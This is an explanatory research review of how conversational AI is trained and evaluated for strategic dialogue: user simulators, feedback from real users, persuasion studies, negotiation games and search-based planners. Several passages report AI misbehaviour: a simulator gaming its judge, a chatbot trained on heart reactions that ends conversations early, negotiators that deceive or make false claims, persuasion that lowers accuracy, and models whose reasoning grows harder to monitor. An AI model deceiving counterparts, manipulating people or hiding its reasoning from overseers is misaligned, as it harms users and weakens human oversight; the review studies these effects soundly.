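In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how differently real people and simulated customers react to the same agent, GPT-5.2. They had 451 people play the customers in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark that Zeng and colleagues used, and compared them with 31 simulated customers.

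The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. The same agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. Simulated customers were wordier and more polite, and they volunteered more information. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Real customers were more likely to complain when something went wrong.

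The researchers combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100: four of the customers' behavior, one of the agent's success rate, and one of the customers' ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

This gap affects which strategies a model can learn. If the simulated customer gives an order number and every relevant detail in the first message, the agent gains nothing by asking for them. It may never learn to ask for them when a customer only says they want help with a return.

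People also disagreed with the benchmark's verifiable reward. They judged that 70.6% of the conversations that earned no reward were successful, and that 33% of those that earned the full reward were unsuccessful or only partly successful. But people can be wrong, because a customer can't see the database and may believe an agent that falsely reports success. The benchmark also has known errors. The people in the study were playing assigned roles and had no refund of their own at stake.

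Suh and colleagues tested how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's value to people. They recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants. For at least five turns, each participant saw both assistants' replies side by side and chose one, and the conversation continued from that reply.

People chose the assistant trained with plain role-play over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, even though the role-play assistant's score with its own simulated partner had risen by 20 points out of 100. The assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of those with the role-play assistant.

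So training against a simulator can produce an improvement that people notice, if the simulator has learned from people. The study is less informative about strategy. Because each conversation continued from whichever reply the person preferred, neither assistant controlled its course. An assistant that asked a question to write a better draft two turns later could lose the first comparison, and any benefit from the question would go to both assistants. Giving each person one assistant for the whole task would be a better way to measure long-range strategy.

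### Making the simulator more human

It is hard to make a simulator realistic by giving it a description of real people. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave a GPT-5-mini simulator a persona based on their findings, some of its behavior became more like people's, but its overall realism index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* first trains a simulator to reproduce the user's side of real conversations, then freezes it and trains the dialogue agent against it with GRPO. The researchers report better results on several dialogue tasks than with a simulator that only follows a prompt.

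Their theoretical argument is that small errors in a simulator accumulate. If δᵢ measures how much the simulator's replies differ from a real user's at turn i, and H is the number of turns, then

gap ≤ R × [Hδ₀ + (H − 1)δ₁ + … + δ₍H₋₁₎]

Here the gap is the difference between a policy's total reward with real users and with the simulator, and R is the largest reward possible at any turn. An early error has the largest multiplier because it affects every later turn. If the error is the same at every turn, the limit on the gap grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

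That result applies when every turn earns a reward. With a single outcome reward, only the distribution of final states matters, and the same reasoning limits the gap to R times the plain sum of the errors. If the error is 0.05 at each of ten turns, the gap is at most 0.5R, compared with 2.75R when every turn is rewarded. Both figures are worst cases. A simulator could differ from people in spelling at every turn without affecting the outcome, or differ at one decisive turn and ruin the policy.

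Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a simulator to be hard to tell from a particular person. A judge model sees the person's earlier messages, their real reply and the simulator's reply. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply looks more human, to 7, if the simulator's does. The reward is

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 5 therefore gets the same reward as a score of 7. The researchers added this cap because early versions of the simulator learned to get the judge to rate them as more human than real people, a form of reward hacking.

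They then asked 360 people to pick out the real user's reply. In chatbot conversations, people chose the simulator's reply 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a simulator rewarded for matching the content of the real reply. On Reddit, the figures were 50% and 52%. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so 57% may mean that the simulator still exaggerates the traits people expect in human writing.

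A simulator could also write convincingly human messages but not react as a human would, for example by accepting a bad offer that most people would refuse. UserLM-8B, which also learned from real users' messages, scored only 62.0 on the index used by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, which they attribute to it struggling to follow complicated role-play instructions. Many prompted models scored higher. Suh and colleagues got good results from the same kind of training, but in open conversations where the simulated user had only a general aim. The best simulator for training may therefore depend on the task.

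### Learning from users' own reactions

Developers can train models on the reactions of real users instead of simulated ones. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot at Meta to get more Love reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions from the conversation so far, and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

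Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average predictions closely tracked how often users gave Love reactions, with a correlation of 0.95. When the researchers gave the reward model a large weight in training and released the resulting chatbot to a random group of users, Love reactions rose by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies.

But the chatbot had also learned to say "bye" more often, in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and it sometimes ended conversations that the user had just begun. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. If each extra goodbye doubled the chance of a heart, goodbyes would explain only about 2 of the 28 additional hearts per 100,000 replies. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone.

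Real users did give more hearts, so the model wasn't exploiting a simulator's quirks, as it does when it games simulated feedback. But hearts are a poor measure of whether a conversation helped. The chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. A question can be useful for a later answer, but users rarely give it a heart, so rewarding each reply for hearts discouraged asking questions, which is one of the things long-range strategy needs.

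### Selecting replies that change people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest human experiments on persuasion. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after.

The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In the first, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the dialogue so far, how much the person's view would move. At each turn, the speaking model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one predicted to move the person's view the most.

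Imitation added only 0.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Selecting replies added 2.3 points. With selection, the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, moved people by about 9 points instead of 6, matching or beating a version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average from selection, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for it to make much difference.

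The reward model is close to a value function learned from people. It can favor a reply that helps later in the conversation, if such replies persuaded people in the earlier conversations. But it has to run alongside the speaking model during the conversation, and it leaves that model's weights unchanged. Imitation did change the weights, but it barely helped. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, by contrast, training the policy on a reward model helped much more than using the reward model to pick replies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues didn't train a policy on their reward model, so we don't know whether such training could teach a model what the reward model had learned about people.

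Selecting replies using human data also carries a different risk from training on simulated conversations, because the prediction is based on changes in real people's views. It can't reward a phrase merely for working on one simulator. Selection can only choose among replies the model was already likely to produce, which limits how far it can exploit errors in the prediction. In simulated training, the model can try an unusual tactic, get the partner's response, and repeat the tactic thousands of times. This makes it better at finding new strategies, but more likely to find ones that work only on the simulated partner.

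Selecting replies using human data still lowered the share of accurate claims made by the Llama models, by 2.2 percentage points. The models also made 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. Across the study's prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion, so the extra claims would account for perhaps 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The reward model probably learned something besides the number of claims, such as which arguments work on which issues.

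### Persuasion without much strategy

A model can be very persuasive with people without being trained on the outcomes of conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared prompted commercial models with elite debaters, including four world champions. The models moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They also wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters.

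The average length of an utterance in *SOTOPIA-RL* doubled during training, so researchers who test a trained persuader on people should control for length. Otherwise they might credit strategy for an effect that came from saying more.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 persuaded real people in 66% of games, compared with 45% for human persuaders, but often with arguments that wouldn't have persuaded a perfectly rational bot. People seemed to tolerate, and perhaps respond to, a lot of information that wasn't tailored to what they didn't know, so success with people is weak evidence of planning. When the target was the bot, human persuaders could adapt but o3 struggled, so a model that fails with an artificial target may still succeed with people.

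Which outcome researchers reward may also matter. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with prompted models made people more likely to sign a real petition, by an average of 19.7 percentage points in the second of two experiments. The prompts that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Prompting a model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. A policy rewarded for what a simulated person says they believe might therefore learn little about getting real people to act. The evidence that effects on opinions and signing are entirely unrelated is weaker, because the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 percentage points in their effect on signing, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

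### Wary people, high stakes and long relationships

Most participants in these experiments had little reason to resist, because they were in paid studies and signing a petition or changing a survey answer had almost no consequences for them. In the fundraising part of the debaters study, people gave real money to Save the Children, and the models raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers. Those donations are better evidence than survey answers, but giving to charity is still very different from choosing a medical treatment or signing a mortgage.

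*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people are harder to persuade when a chatbot's intent to persuade is disclosed, in a test where 95.7% of the chatbot's claims were accurate. Simulated partners could learn some of this resistance. *UserLM-R1* (2026) tests simulated users on 220 cases in which an agent uses tactics such as false urgency to try to make them abandon their goals. Training against partners that resist would give a policy less reward for crude pressure, but it might also teach subtler pressure.

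The conversations were also short. Those in the 2025 persuasion study lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained. This shows that one conversation can have a lasting effect, but it doesn't show what happens when a person talks to the same model every day and can learn its habits. The cologne buyer's false claim that it could not pay more worked on a seller it would never meet again. Every training episode began with a seller that had no memory of earlier ones, so the reward never included a penalty for getting caught.

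## Tests of what trained models have learned

A model that scores higher after training may have learned a fixed routine, the habits of one opponent, or how to plan by working out where each possible remark would lead. Any of these could produce the same score against the training opponent.

To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the situation and watch the model's next move before any retraining.

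| What the model learned | The partner gives a different answer | A new partner has different habits | New rules make the usual opening backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed routine | Makes the same next move | Makes the same moves | Opens as before |
| One opponent's habits | Adjusts, if that opponent sometimes answers this way | Treats the new partner like the old one | Opens as before |
| How to reason about consequences | Adjusts | Adjusts as evidence comes in | Changes its opening at once |

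If the cologne buyer's instructions said that the seller would leave after a single refusal, a bid of $10 would almost certainly end the negotiation. A buyer that reasons about consequences should then open much higher, while a buyer with a stored habit would still bid $10. The buyer's success with new sellers doesn't show whether it is reasoning or following a habit.

### Three measures of strategic conversation

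In *GameTalk*, Conchello Vendrell and colleagues tried to measure separately the skills that go into a win. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to play games against a fixed copy of the same model. The players talk before they act, and write private reasoning before each message or move. The study uses three measures:

- **Belief accuracy** compares the probabilities that the model assigns to its opponent's moves with the opponent's own probabilities. A perfect match scores 0, and errors make the score negative.
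- **Action quality** rates the model's choice of move on the assumption that its beliefs are right, from 0 for the worst possible choice to 1 for the best.
- **Influence** is the average reward that the best possible reply would earn against what the opponent is about to do. In rock-paper-scissors, with 2 points for a win and 1 for a draw, it is 1 if the opponent chooses evenly among the three moves. If the conversation has made the opponent favor paper, it is higher, because scissors now wins more often.

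The researchers prove that these measures set limits on the reward. Influence is the upper limit, because a model can't earn more on average than the best reply to its opponent would earn. The lower limit is what the model would earn if its beliefs were right, minus an allowance for their being wrong. The allowance is C√(D/2), where C is the difference between the best and worst rewards and D is the error in the model's beliefs. For the untrained model in the first experiment, D was about 0.77, which makes the allowance about 1.24 points in a game where a win is worth 2. With an allowance that large, the lower limit is too loose to be informative, so the upper limit is the useful part of the result.

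### Influence without better beliefs

In the first experiment, the trained model could play only rock or scissors, and its opponent didn't know this. The restriction was meant to stop the model from playing a routine without regard to the conversation. All the trained versions used GRPO.

| Reward in training | Wins | Losses | Belief accuracy | Action quality | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
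| None (untrained model) | 17% | 49% | −0.77 | 0.54 | 1.18 |
| Game result | 42% | 31% | −0.81 | 0.54 | 1.15 |
| Game result and belief accuracy | 21% | 43% | −0.71 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Game result and influence | 56% | 16% | −0.85 | 0.55 | 1.50 |
| Game result, influence and natural speech | 57% | 17% | −0.95 | 0.44 | 1.55 |

Rewarding accurate beliefs made the model's beliefs slightly more accurate, but the model won only half as often as the one trained on the game result alone. Rewarding influence produced many more wins but unnaturally short messages, so the researchers added a reward for natural speech and used this combination in their main experiments. The model trained this way had the highest win rate in the table and the least accurate beliefs.

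The model trained only on the game result more than doubled its wins without improving on any of the three measures. Its average reward rose from 0.61 to 1.10, close to its ceiling of 1.15, so it apparently learned to exploit an opponent it hadn't influenced. Action quality didn't reflect this improvement because each move is scored against the model's own beliefs, which were inaccurate.

In a separate run, Conchello Vendrell and colleagues trained a model on the game result, with a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, and it always played scissors. It won 58% of its games, as many as the models rewarded for influence, though it lost 27%. Its average reward was 1.30, compared with 1.40 for the model rewarded for influence alone. Scissors wins only against paper, so the opponent must have played paper in 58% of these games. Anyone who looked only at wins could mistake this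 fixed routine for skilful conversation.

Belief accuracy could fall even if training didn't damage the model's understanding of its opponent. Suppose a model always assigns a probability of one third to each move. Its error is zero if the opponent chooses evenly. If the model talks the opponent into playing paper 70% of the time, the error rises to 0.28, although the model's estimates haven't changed. The actual increase was smaller, from 0.77 to 0.95. So the safer conclusion is that the model learned to influence its opponent without learning to predict it any better. Training on outcomes can teach this because it only has to reinforce words that tend to precede a win, whether or not the model can predict how the opponent will respond to them.

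### Three full games

The main experiments compared GRPO with filtered imitation, which trains on the highest-scoring conversations, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the one with the better outcome more likely. All three methods used the rewards for influence and natural speech.

| Game and measure | Untrained | Filtered imitation | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
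| Unrestricted rock-paper-scissors: wins | 31% | 51% | 73% | 71% |
| Price competition: share of the largest possible profit | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Bargaining: power, where 0.5 is an even split | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

In unrestricted rock-paper-scissors, the gains came with better moves rather than more influence. With GRPO, action quality rose from 0.52 to 0.84, while influence fell from 1.58 to 1.51. Of the three models, the one trained by imitation had the most influence (1.73) and the most accurate beliefs but won the fewest games.

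The influence figures are also rough. GRPO's average reward was 1.63, above its supposed ceiling of 1.51, and the model that always played scissors also exceeded its ceiling. This would be impossible if the researchers knew the opponent's exact probabilities. They estimated those probabilities by asking the opponent without letting it reason first, although its private reasoning can change its move. The rise in influence from 1.15 to 1.50 in the restricted game is probably real, because it is larger than these discrepancies and losses fell by half.

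In the price competition, two firms sell the same product for five rounds, and the firm with the lower price makes all the sales. If both keep to the most profitable price, each earns 0.5. The DPO model learned to speak in favor of high prices and then undercut its opponent. In the sample game, about face cream that costs $70 to make, the opponent charged between $135 and $150, and the model undercut it every time. The opponent never retaliated. Before the last round, the opponent said it would accept $145, and it charged that price. The model could have earned $57,720 by charging $144, but it charged $112 and earned $39,480. It had evidently learned to deceive this opponent, but not to make full use of what the opponent told it. In this game too, its beliefs were less accurate on average than the untrained model's (−1.65 compared with −1.43).

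In the bargaining game, the trained model played a shop negotiating how many units to buy and at what price. In the sample conversation, the seller was offering hiking boots that cost it $40 a pair. It opened with ten pairs at $30 each, already a loss of $100, and eventually accepted $8.33 each for 15 pairs. Almost any persistent buyer would look powerful against an opponent that sells at a loss. The researchers didn't report their three measures for this game, and they haven't tested any of these strategies on people.

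### Knowing what the other side wants

A model can also understand its partner without influencing it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. They had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery date, car model and warranty, and each side privately valued them differently. In some negotiations, one or both sides also received a ranked list of what mattered to the other, with advice to demand something in return for every concession. The models had no special training for the task.

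On a scale from 0, the worst acceptable deal, to 1, the ideal one, uninformed sellers scored 0.446 and their buyers 0.650. When only the seller had the list, the seller's score fell to 0.402 and the buyer's rose to 0.719. The seller's drop is small enough to be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. Negotiations with an informed seller also failed more often, 22% of the time compared with 13%. Results were similar in the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, where the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller again gained nothing.

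By the middle of a negotiation, models that had been given a list of the other side's priorities identified those priorities in their private reasoning with an accuracy above 0.7. Much of this was repetition of the list, so it is weak evidence that they could work out preferences for themselves. Models without the list still did better than chance, which shows that they inferred something from the conversation.

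The failure came in the offers: when a language model gave ground on something it thought the other side wanted, it usually gained nothing on its own priorities in the same move. When the two sides wanted different options on a term such as the interior or warranty, buyers got their way in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a higher price. The final price was closely related to the first price mentioned, and only weakly to how much either side cared about price. Opening offers weren't assigned at random, though, so this doesn't prove that they determined the final price.

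Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to write down something to give and something to ask for in return before every offer. This made individual offers look more strategic but didn't make the final deals more efficient. Among informed pairs, failures rose from 13% to 20%. In one exchange, each offer was a sensible trade, but the second undid the first. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for $7,000 for its old car, and the seller responded by offering free accessories in return for lowering that figure to $5,000.

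The instructions may have contributed to the generosity, since they told both sides that making a deal was important and, in later turns, to "CONVERGE toward a deal". A model told to pursue only its own result might have used the list more aggressively. But the instructions applied to both sides, so they don't explain why the seller's information helped the buyer.

### Opponents with a known best reply

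In most of these experiments, the opponent is another language model whose reactions no one can calculate, so nobody knows how well a perfect player would have done. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces that opponent with a program. The program has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance, and it uses fixed probability rules to choose whether to accept, walk away or make another offer. A language model only puts these decisions into words. Because the researchers know the rules, they can compute an optimal strategy by working backward from the last round and use it as a reference.

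In one test, 13 general-purpose models each took part in 1,800 negotiations. Twelve closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but their share of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, closed about half and kept 19%. A simple program that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer kept 39%, so the better models were doing more than following a routine like this. The best model reached only about 77% of the reference score.

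Here too, the accuracy of a model's beliefs poorly predicted its results. Each model reported its estimate of the opponent's hidden characteristics as it negotiated. Grok 4.20 had the lowest error but came ninth in surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 had the highest error and came fifth and fourth. None of the leading models' estimates improved over ten rounds, and some got worse.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of each model's shortfall by giving it more information about its opponent. They first supplied the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the opponent's characteristics, and then supplied the true characteristics. Any shortfall that remained after the second step had to come from using the information poorly.

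Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the ideal probabilities closed only 1% of its gap to the reference, while giving it the true characteristics more than closed the gap. The model could beat the reference because the researchers calculated the reference with rounded values. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained even with full information.

So a strong model could exploit a price limit it knew for certain, but gained almost nothing from knowing how likely each possible limit was. Planning a conversation depends heavily on using such probabilities, because the value of a question depends on the answers it might bring. The probabilities may also have been hard to use in the form given, which would make the models look worse at planning than they are. The car sellers, by contrast, gained nothing from being told the truth, probably because their task was different. A known price limit translates directly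 into an offer, whereas a list of preferences over ten terms helps only a negotiator that can arrange a series of trades.

Neither study tested a model trained on the outcomes of negotiations, but *TERMS-Bench* would be well suited to testing one. An experimenter could change the opponent's hidden limit, keep its opening offer the same, and see when, if ever, the trained model's bids begin to differ.

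### What private reasoning can show

Most of these models write private reasoning before they speak, but a plan written there may not show that the model planned. The cologne buyer's note was about bidding $28 next, yet it then bid $30. The transcripts in *GameTalk* give another reason for caution.

In one restricted game, the opponent announced that it would play paper. The trained model wrote that rock would tie with paper, which is wrong, and suggested playing rock. The opponent stuck with paper to beat rock, and the model played scissors and won. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues describe this as a feint. The message worked like one, but the model's reasoning contains no plan to mislead. In another game, a model rewarded for influence wrote that it would counter rock with scissors, because "rock beats scissors". It said only "rock" to its opponent and then played scissors, which loses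 to rock. It won because the opponent played paper.

These are two selected games, but they show that a model can use an effective tactic without writing a correct explanation of it. The researchers measured beliefs without any written reasoning, so a model that worked out its opponent's next move in writing would have known more than its score suggests. The text of these two games shows little sign of understanding that the score missed.

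A model may also reason without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written reasoning, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra also improved greatly on Sally-Anne tasks, which ask where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. A model can therefore track another person's mistaken belief without leaving any text for a researcher to read.

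The trained negotiators and game players are much smaller than Astra, so this doesn't show that they plan silently. But it does mean that an absence of written plans will become weaker evidence as researchers train stronger models. Reinforcement learning may add to the problem, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that it can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. But an earlier OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer reasoning generally made it easier to detect what a model was doing, and that reinforcement learning had not made detection much harder at the scale of the leading models at the time. The two results are compatible, because a model may be able to control what its reasoning shows without often doing so.

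Written reasoning is more useful when researchers experiment on it. A researcher could stop the cologne buyer after it had written that it would try $28 next, change the figure to $40, and let it continue. If the bid moved toward $40, the note would be helping to set the price. If the buyer still bid $30, something other than the note must have determined the bid.

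## Comparisons of trained models with systems that search

To test whether a search-based planner still helps a model after training on outcomes, researchers need to compare four versions of the model: the original, one with only the training, one with only the planner, and one with both.

### Training and search in one small network

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues built all four versions. They introduced the game, later used by Chawla and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues, in which players divide books, hats and balls. The items together are worth 10 points to each player, and players earn nothing if they fail to agree.

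The researchers started with a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, and trained it to imitate people playing the game. It learned to predict both players' words, so it could also simulate a conversation by itself. For the reinforcement learning version, the network then held 4,086 negotiations with a frozen copy of the imitation network. After every four updates from these negotiations, the researchers made one imitation update to keep the network's language human. They froze the partner because when both copies learned, their language stopped resembling people's.

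The search version did the following before each message:

1. The network wrote 10 possible messages.
2. It continued the conversation from each one to the end, five times over, writing both sides.
3. The program worked out how many points each imagined deal would bring. It reduced the figure if the two players seemed likely to record different deals, since that earns zero.
4. It averaged the five results for each message and sent the message with the highest average.

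The researchers tested every version with the imitation network as the partner, and with people who thought they were playing another person.

| Version | Points with simulated partner | Points with people | Deals with people | Points per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Imitation with search | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
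| Reinforcement learning with search | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

With the simulated partner, search added 1.9 points to the imitation network's score and 1.2 to the trained network's, so training had perhaps captured a third of the benefit of search. Even that may be an overestimate, because the trained network already scored 7.1 out of 10 and had less room to improve.

In negotiations with people, search raised the imitation network's average score by 0.5 points and the trained network's by 0.3, but training lowered the average whether or not the network searched. Lewis and colleagues write that their trained agents outperformed the imitation network with people. The trained network did earn more points per deal and finish closer to its human partners' scores (0.7 points behind, compared with 1.1), but it averaged fewer points overall because more people walked away. The version with both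 training and search earned 8.0 points per deal and failed to reach a deal 43% of the time. If it had reached deals as often as the imitation network, it would have averaged about 6.1 points.

The researchers found that the goal-driven versions tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people. Training and search shared this weakness because they had the same source of information about how a partner behaves. The trained network had been trained by negotiating with the imitation network, and the search simulated its partner's replies with the network it was steering. In the test with the simulated partner, the imitation network with search was predicting the replies of a copy of itself, though without access to that copy's values for the items.

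Search may have done better than training with people because search only chose among the imitation network's own messages, while training could make the network more insistent than the people it had learned from.

In one conversation, each of the two hats was worth 5 points to the network with both training and search, and everything else was worth nothing. It proposed taking everything except the ball, then gave up the worthless books as if this were a concession, and got both hats. This looks like planning, but we can't tell from this conversation whether the tactic came from the weights or from the 50 simulated conversations used to choose each message, so it is useful to test the versions separately.

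### Planners that tell a language model what to do

Later systems separated planning from writing messages more sharply. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for Europe. Players negotiate in private, then all submit their orders at once, and they may break their promises. Cicero's planning program predicted what the other players would do from the board and the conversation so far. It then chose Cicero's orders and the moves to seek from the player Cicero was talking to. A language model wrote messages to fit that plan.

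*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes Cicero as reaching human-level play with a language model of only 2.7 billion parameters, after extensive training on human games. It also cites a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues that attributes Cicero's success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication. If that is right, most of Cicero's skill was in its planner.

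Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, showed that a planner needs no training at all. Their system, GDP-Zero, tries to persuade someone to donate to the charity Save the Children. It searches over types of move, such as proposing a donation, and ChatGPT plays every part in the search. Each simulation has five steps:

1. The program starts from the real conversation and follows the most promising sequence of moves until it reaches a point it hasn't explored.
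2. ChatGPT writes the persuader's message for each move and the other person's reply.
3. At the new point, ChatGPT suggests which moves could come next.
4. The program adds a question asking whether the person would like to donate, and ChatGPT answers it several times in the person's role.
5. The share of favorable answers updates the average value of every move on the path.

The program decides how promising a move is with the formula

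score = Q + c × √(total tries) / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average value so far, N is the number of times the program has tried it, and c controls how much it explores. Suppose c is 1, one move has averaged 0.5 over six tries, and another scored 0.4 on its only try. Their scores are about 0.88 and 1.72, so the program tries the second move next, in case its first result was unlucky. When the simulations are over, the program picks the move it tried most often and sends the best message that ChatGPT has already written for it.

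The search tree stores sequences of moves, and ChatGPT can write new replies each time the program passes through the same point. Otherwise, one strange reply would affect every simulation that continued from it.

Planning brought modest gains for the time it took. ChatGPT compared replies written with and without planning at 154 points in conversations. It preferred the planned reply 51% of the time with 10 simulations, which took 36 seconds, and 59% of the time with 50 simulations, which took more than 12 minutes per reply.

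The researchers also tested the system on people, since ChatGPT might favor replies that had worked on ChatGPT. Forty people talked to GDP-Zero and 35 talked to plain ChatGPT. The GDP-Zero group rated their system as more convincing (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5) and less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). Their average probability of donating was 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the ChatGPT group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People therefore seem to have noticed some benefit from lookahead, but the test doesn't establish that lookahead would raise more money.

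### Training the planner instead of the speaker

Several systems combine training with planning by training a separate component to guide the language model. In *Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a small network picks the next move from a fixed list, which has 11 moves for a buyer haggling over second-hand goods. GPT-3.5 then turns the move into a message. The system uses the network's top move immediately if its probability is clearly higher than the runner-up's, and otherwise runs a tree search like GDP-Zero's.

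The small network first learned from human dialogues that a judge model had scored, then from moves chosen by tree search. This is a form of expert iteration. The following table shows how the bargaining results changed with how often the system searched. The benefit scores how good the price was for the buyer, and its average counts failed negotiations as zero. The last column is that average divided by the deal rate.

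| Moves chosen by search | Deals | Average benefit | Benefit per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.411 | 0.55 |
| 22.3% | 83.0% | 0.310 | 0.37 |
| 51.4% | 94.7% | 0.312 | 0.33 |
| 60.3% | 96.8% | 0.286 | 0.30 |
| All | 97.3% | 0.273 | 0.28 |

With search, the buyer closed nearly every deal but got about half the benefit, so it did best without search. He and colleagues suggest that the search ended a negotiation as soon as the price passed a set threshold, while the small network had learned from the search's more profitable conversations. If so, the table compares two goals rather than two ways of planning. A search program that gave more weight to price might have kept negotiating for a better one.

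In tasks where both sides want the same thing, adding search raised the trained network's success rate, from 90.0% to 99.2% in emotional support and from 94.7% to 97.4% in language tutoring. But the search used the trained network to suggest which moves to explore. When ChatGPT made the suggestions instead, search succeeded in only 75.2% of tutoring conversations, far below the trained network's 94.7% without search. Much of the search's success in tutoring therefore depended on what the network had already learned.

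The emotional support scores are hard to believe in any case. With search, conversations succeeded in 2.13 turns on average, and the researchers acknowledge that people's problems are unlikely to be solved so quickly. GPT-3.5 played the troubled person in both the search and the test, and also judged when the problem was solved, so the search could look very effective just by finding replies that this one model would label a solution.

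*EPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed list of moves with free text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reads the conversation and writes a strategy of up to ten words, such as eliciting empathy by telling a personal story. A larger model whose weights don't change, usually GPT-4o, reads the strategy and writes the message, and it can ignore strategies it judges to be poor. The Llama model's training rewards came from GPT-4o, which picked out the strategies that had been critical to the result of each finished conversation. Those strategies received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0.

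On SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, with GPT-4o playing both characters, the average goal score was 6.27 out of 10 without an adviser. It was 6.50 with an untrained Llama adviser, 7.20 after the adviser was trained with reinforcement learning, and 7.78 after several rounds of self-play. GPT-4o did worse as an adviser (6.73) than the much smaller trained model. Self-play raised the goal score from 7.20 to 7.78 but left the average over all seven of SOTOPIA's criteria at 3.58, so the other six scores must have fallen by as much in total.

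Those results come from conversations in which both characters had the adviser. When only one character had the trained adviser and GPT-4o played both, that character reached its goal less fully than its partner did, especially in competitive situations such as negotiation. The researchers suggest that the character's messages revealed its strategy and the partner exploited it. The adviser may have learned to help two people reach an agreement, which is useful but different from learning to get one's own way.

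They also trained one Llama model to write both the strategy and the message. It scored 6.65 on the hard scenarios, compared with 6.76 for a Llama adviser with GPT-4o as the speaker. Both Llama models had learned only by imitation. The researchers present this as support for separating the two jobs, but the separate system scored only 0.11 points higher, and its speaker was a much larger model. A fair test would use the same base model for every role and train both arrangements on outcomes.

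### A forecaster in place of search

In *Planning without Search*, Hong and colleagues guided GPT-4 with a small external forecasting network that does no search. They compared this approach with trained policies and with search, using the game Avalon and a persuasion task in which a simulated donor could give up to $2.

| System | Avalon wins | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy (ArCHer) | 19% | $0.36 |
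| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 21% | $0.54 |
| General search, 5 simulations | 22% | $0.52 |
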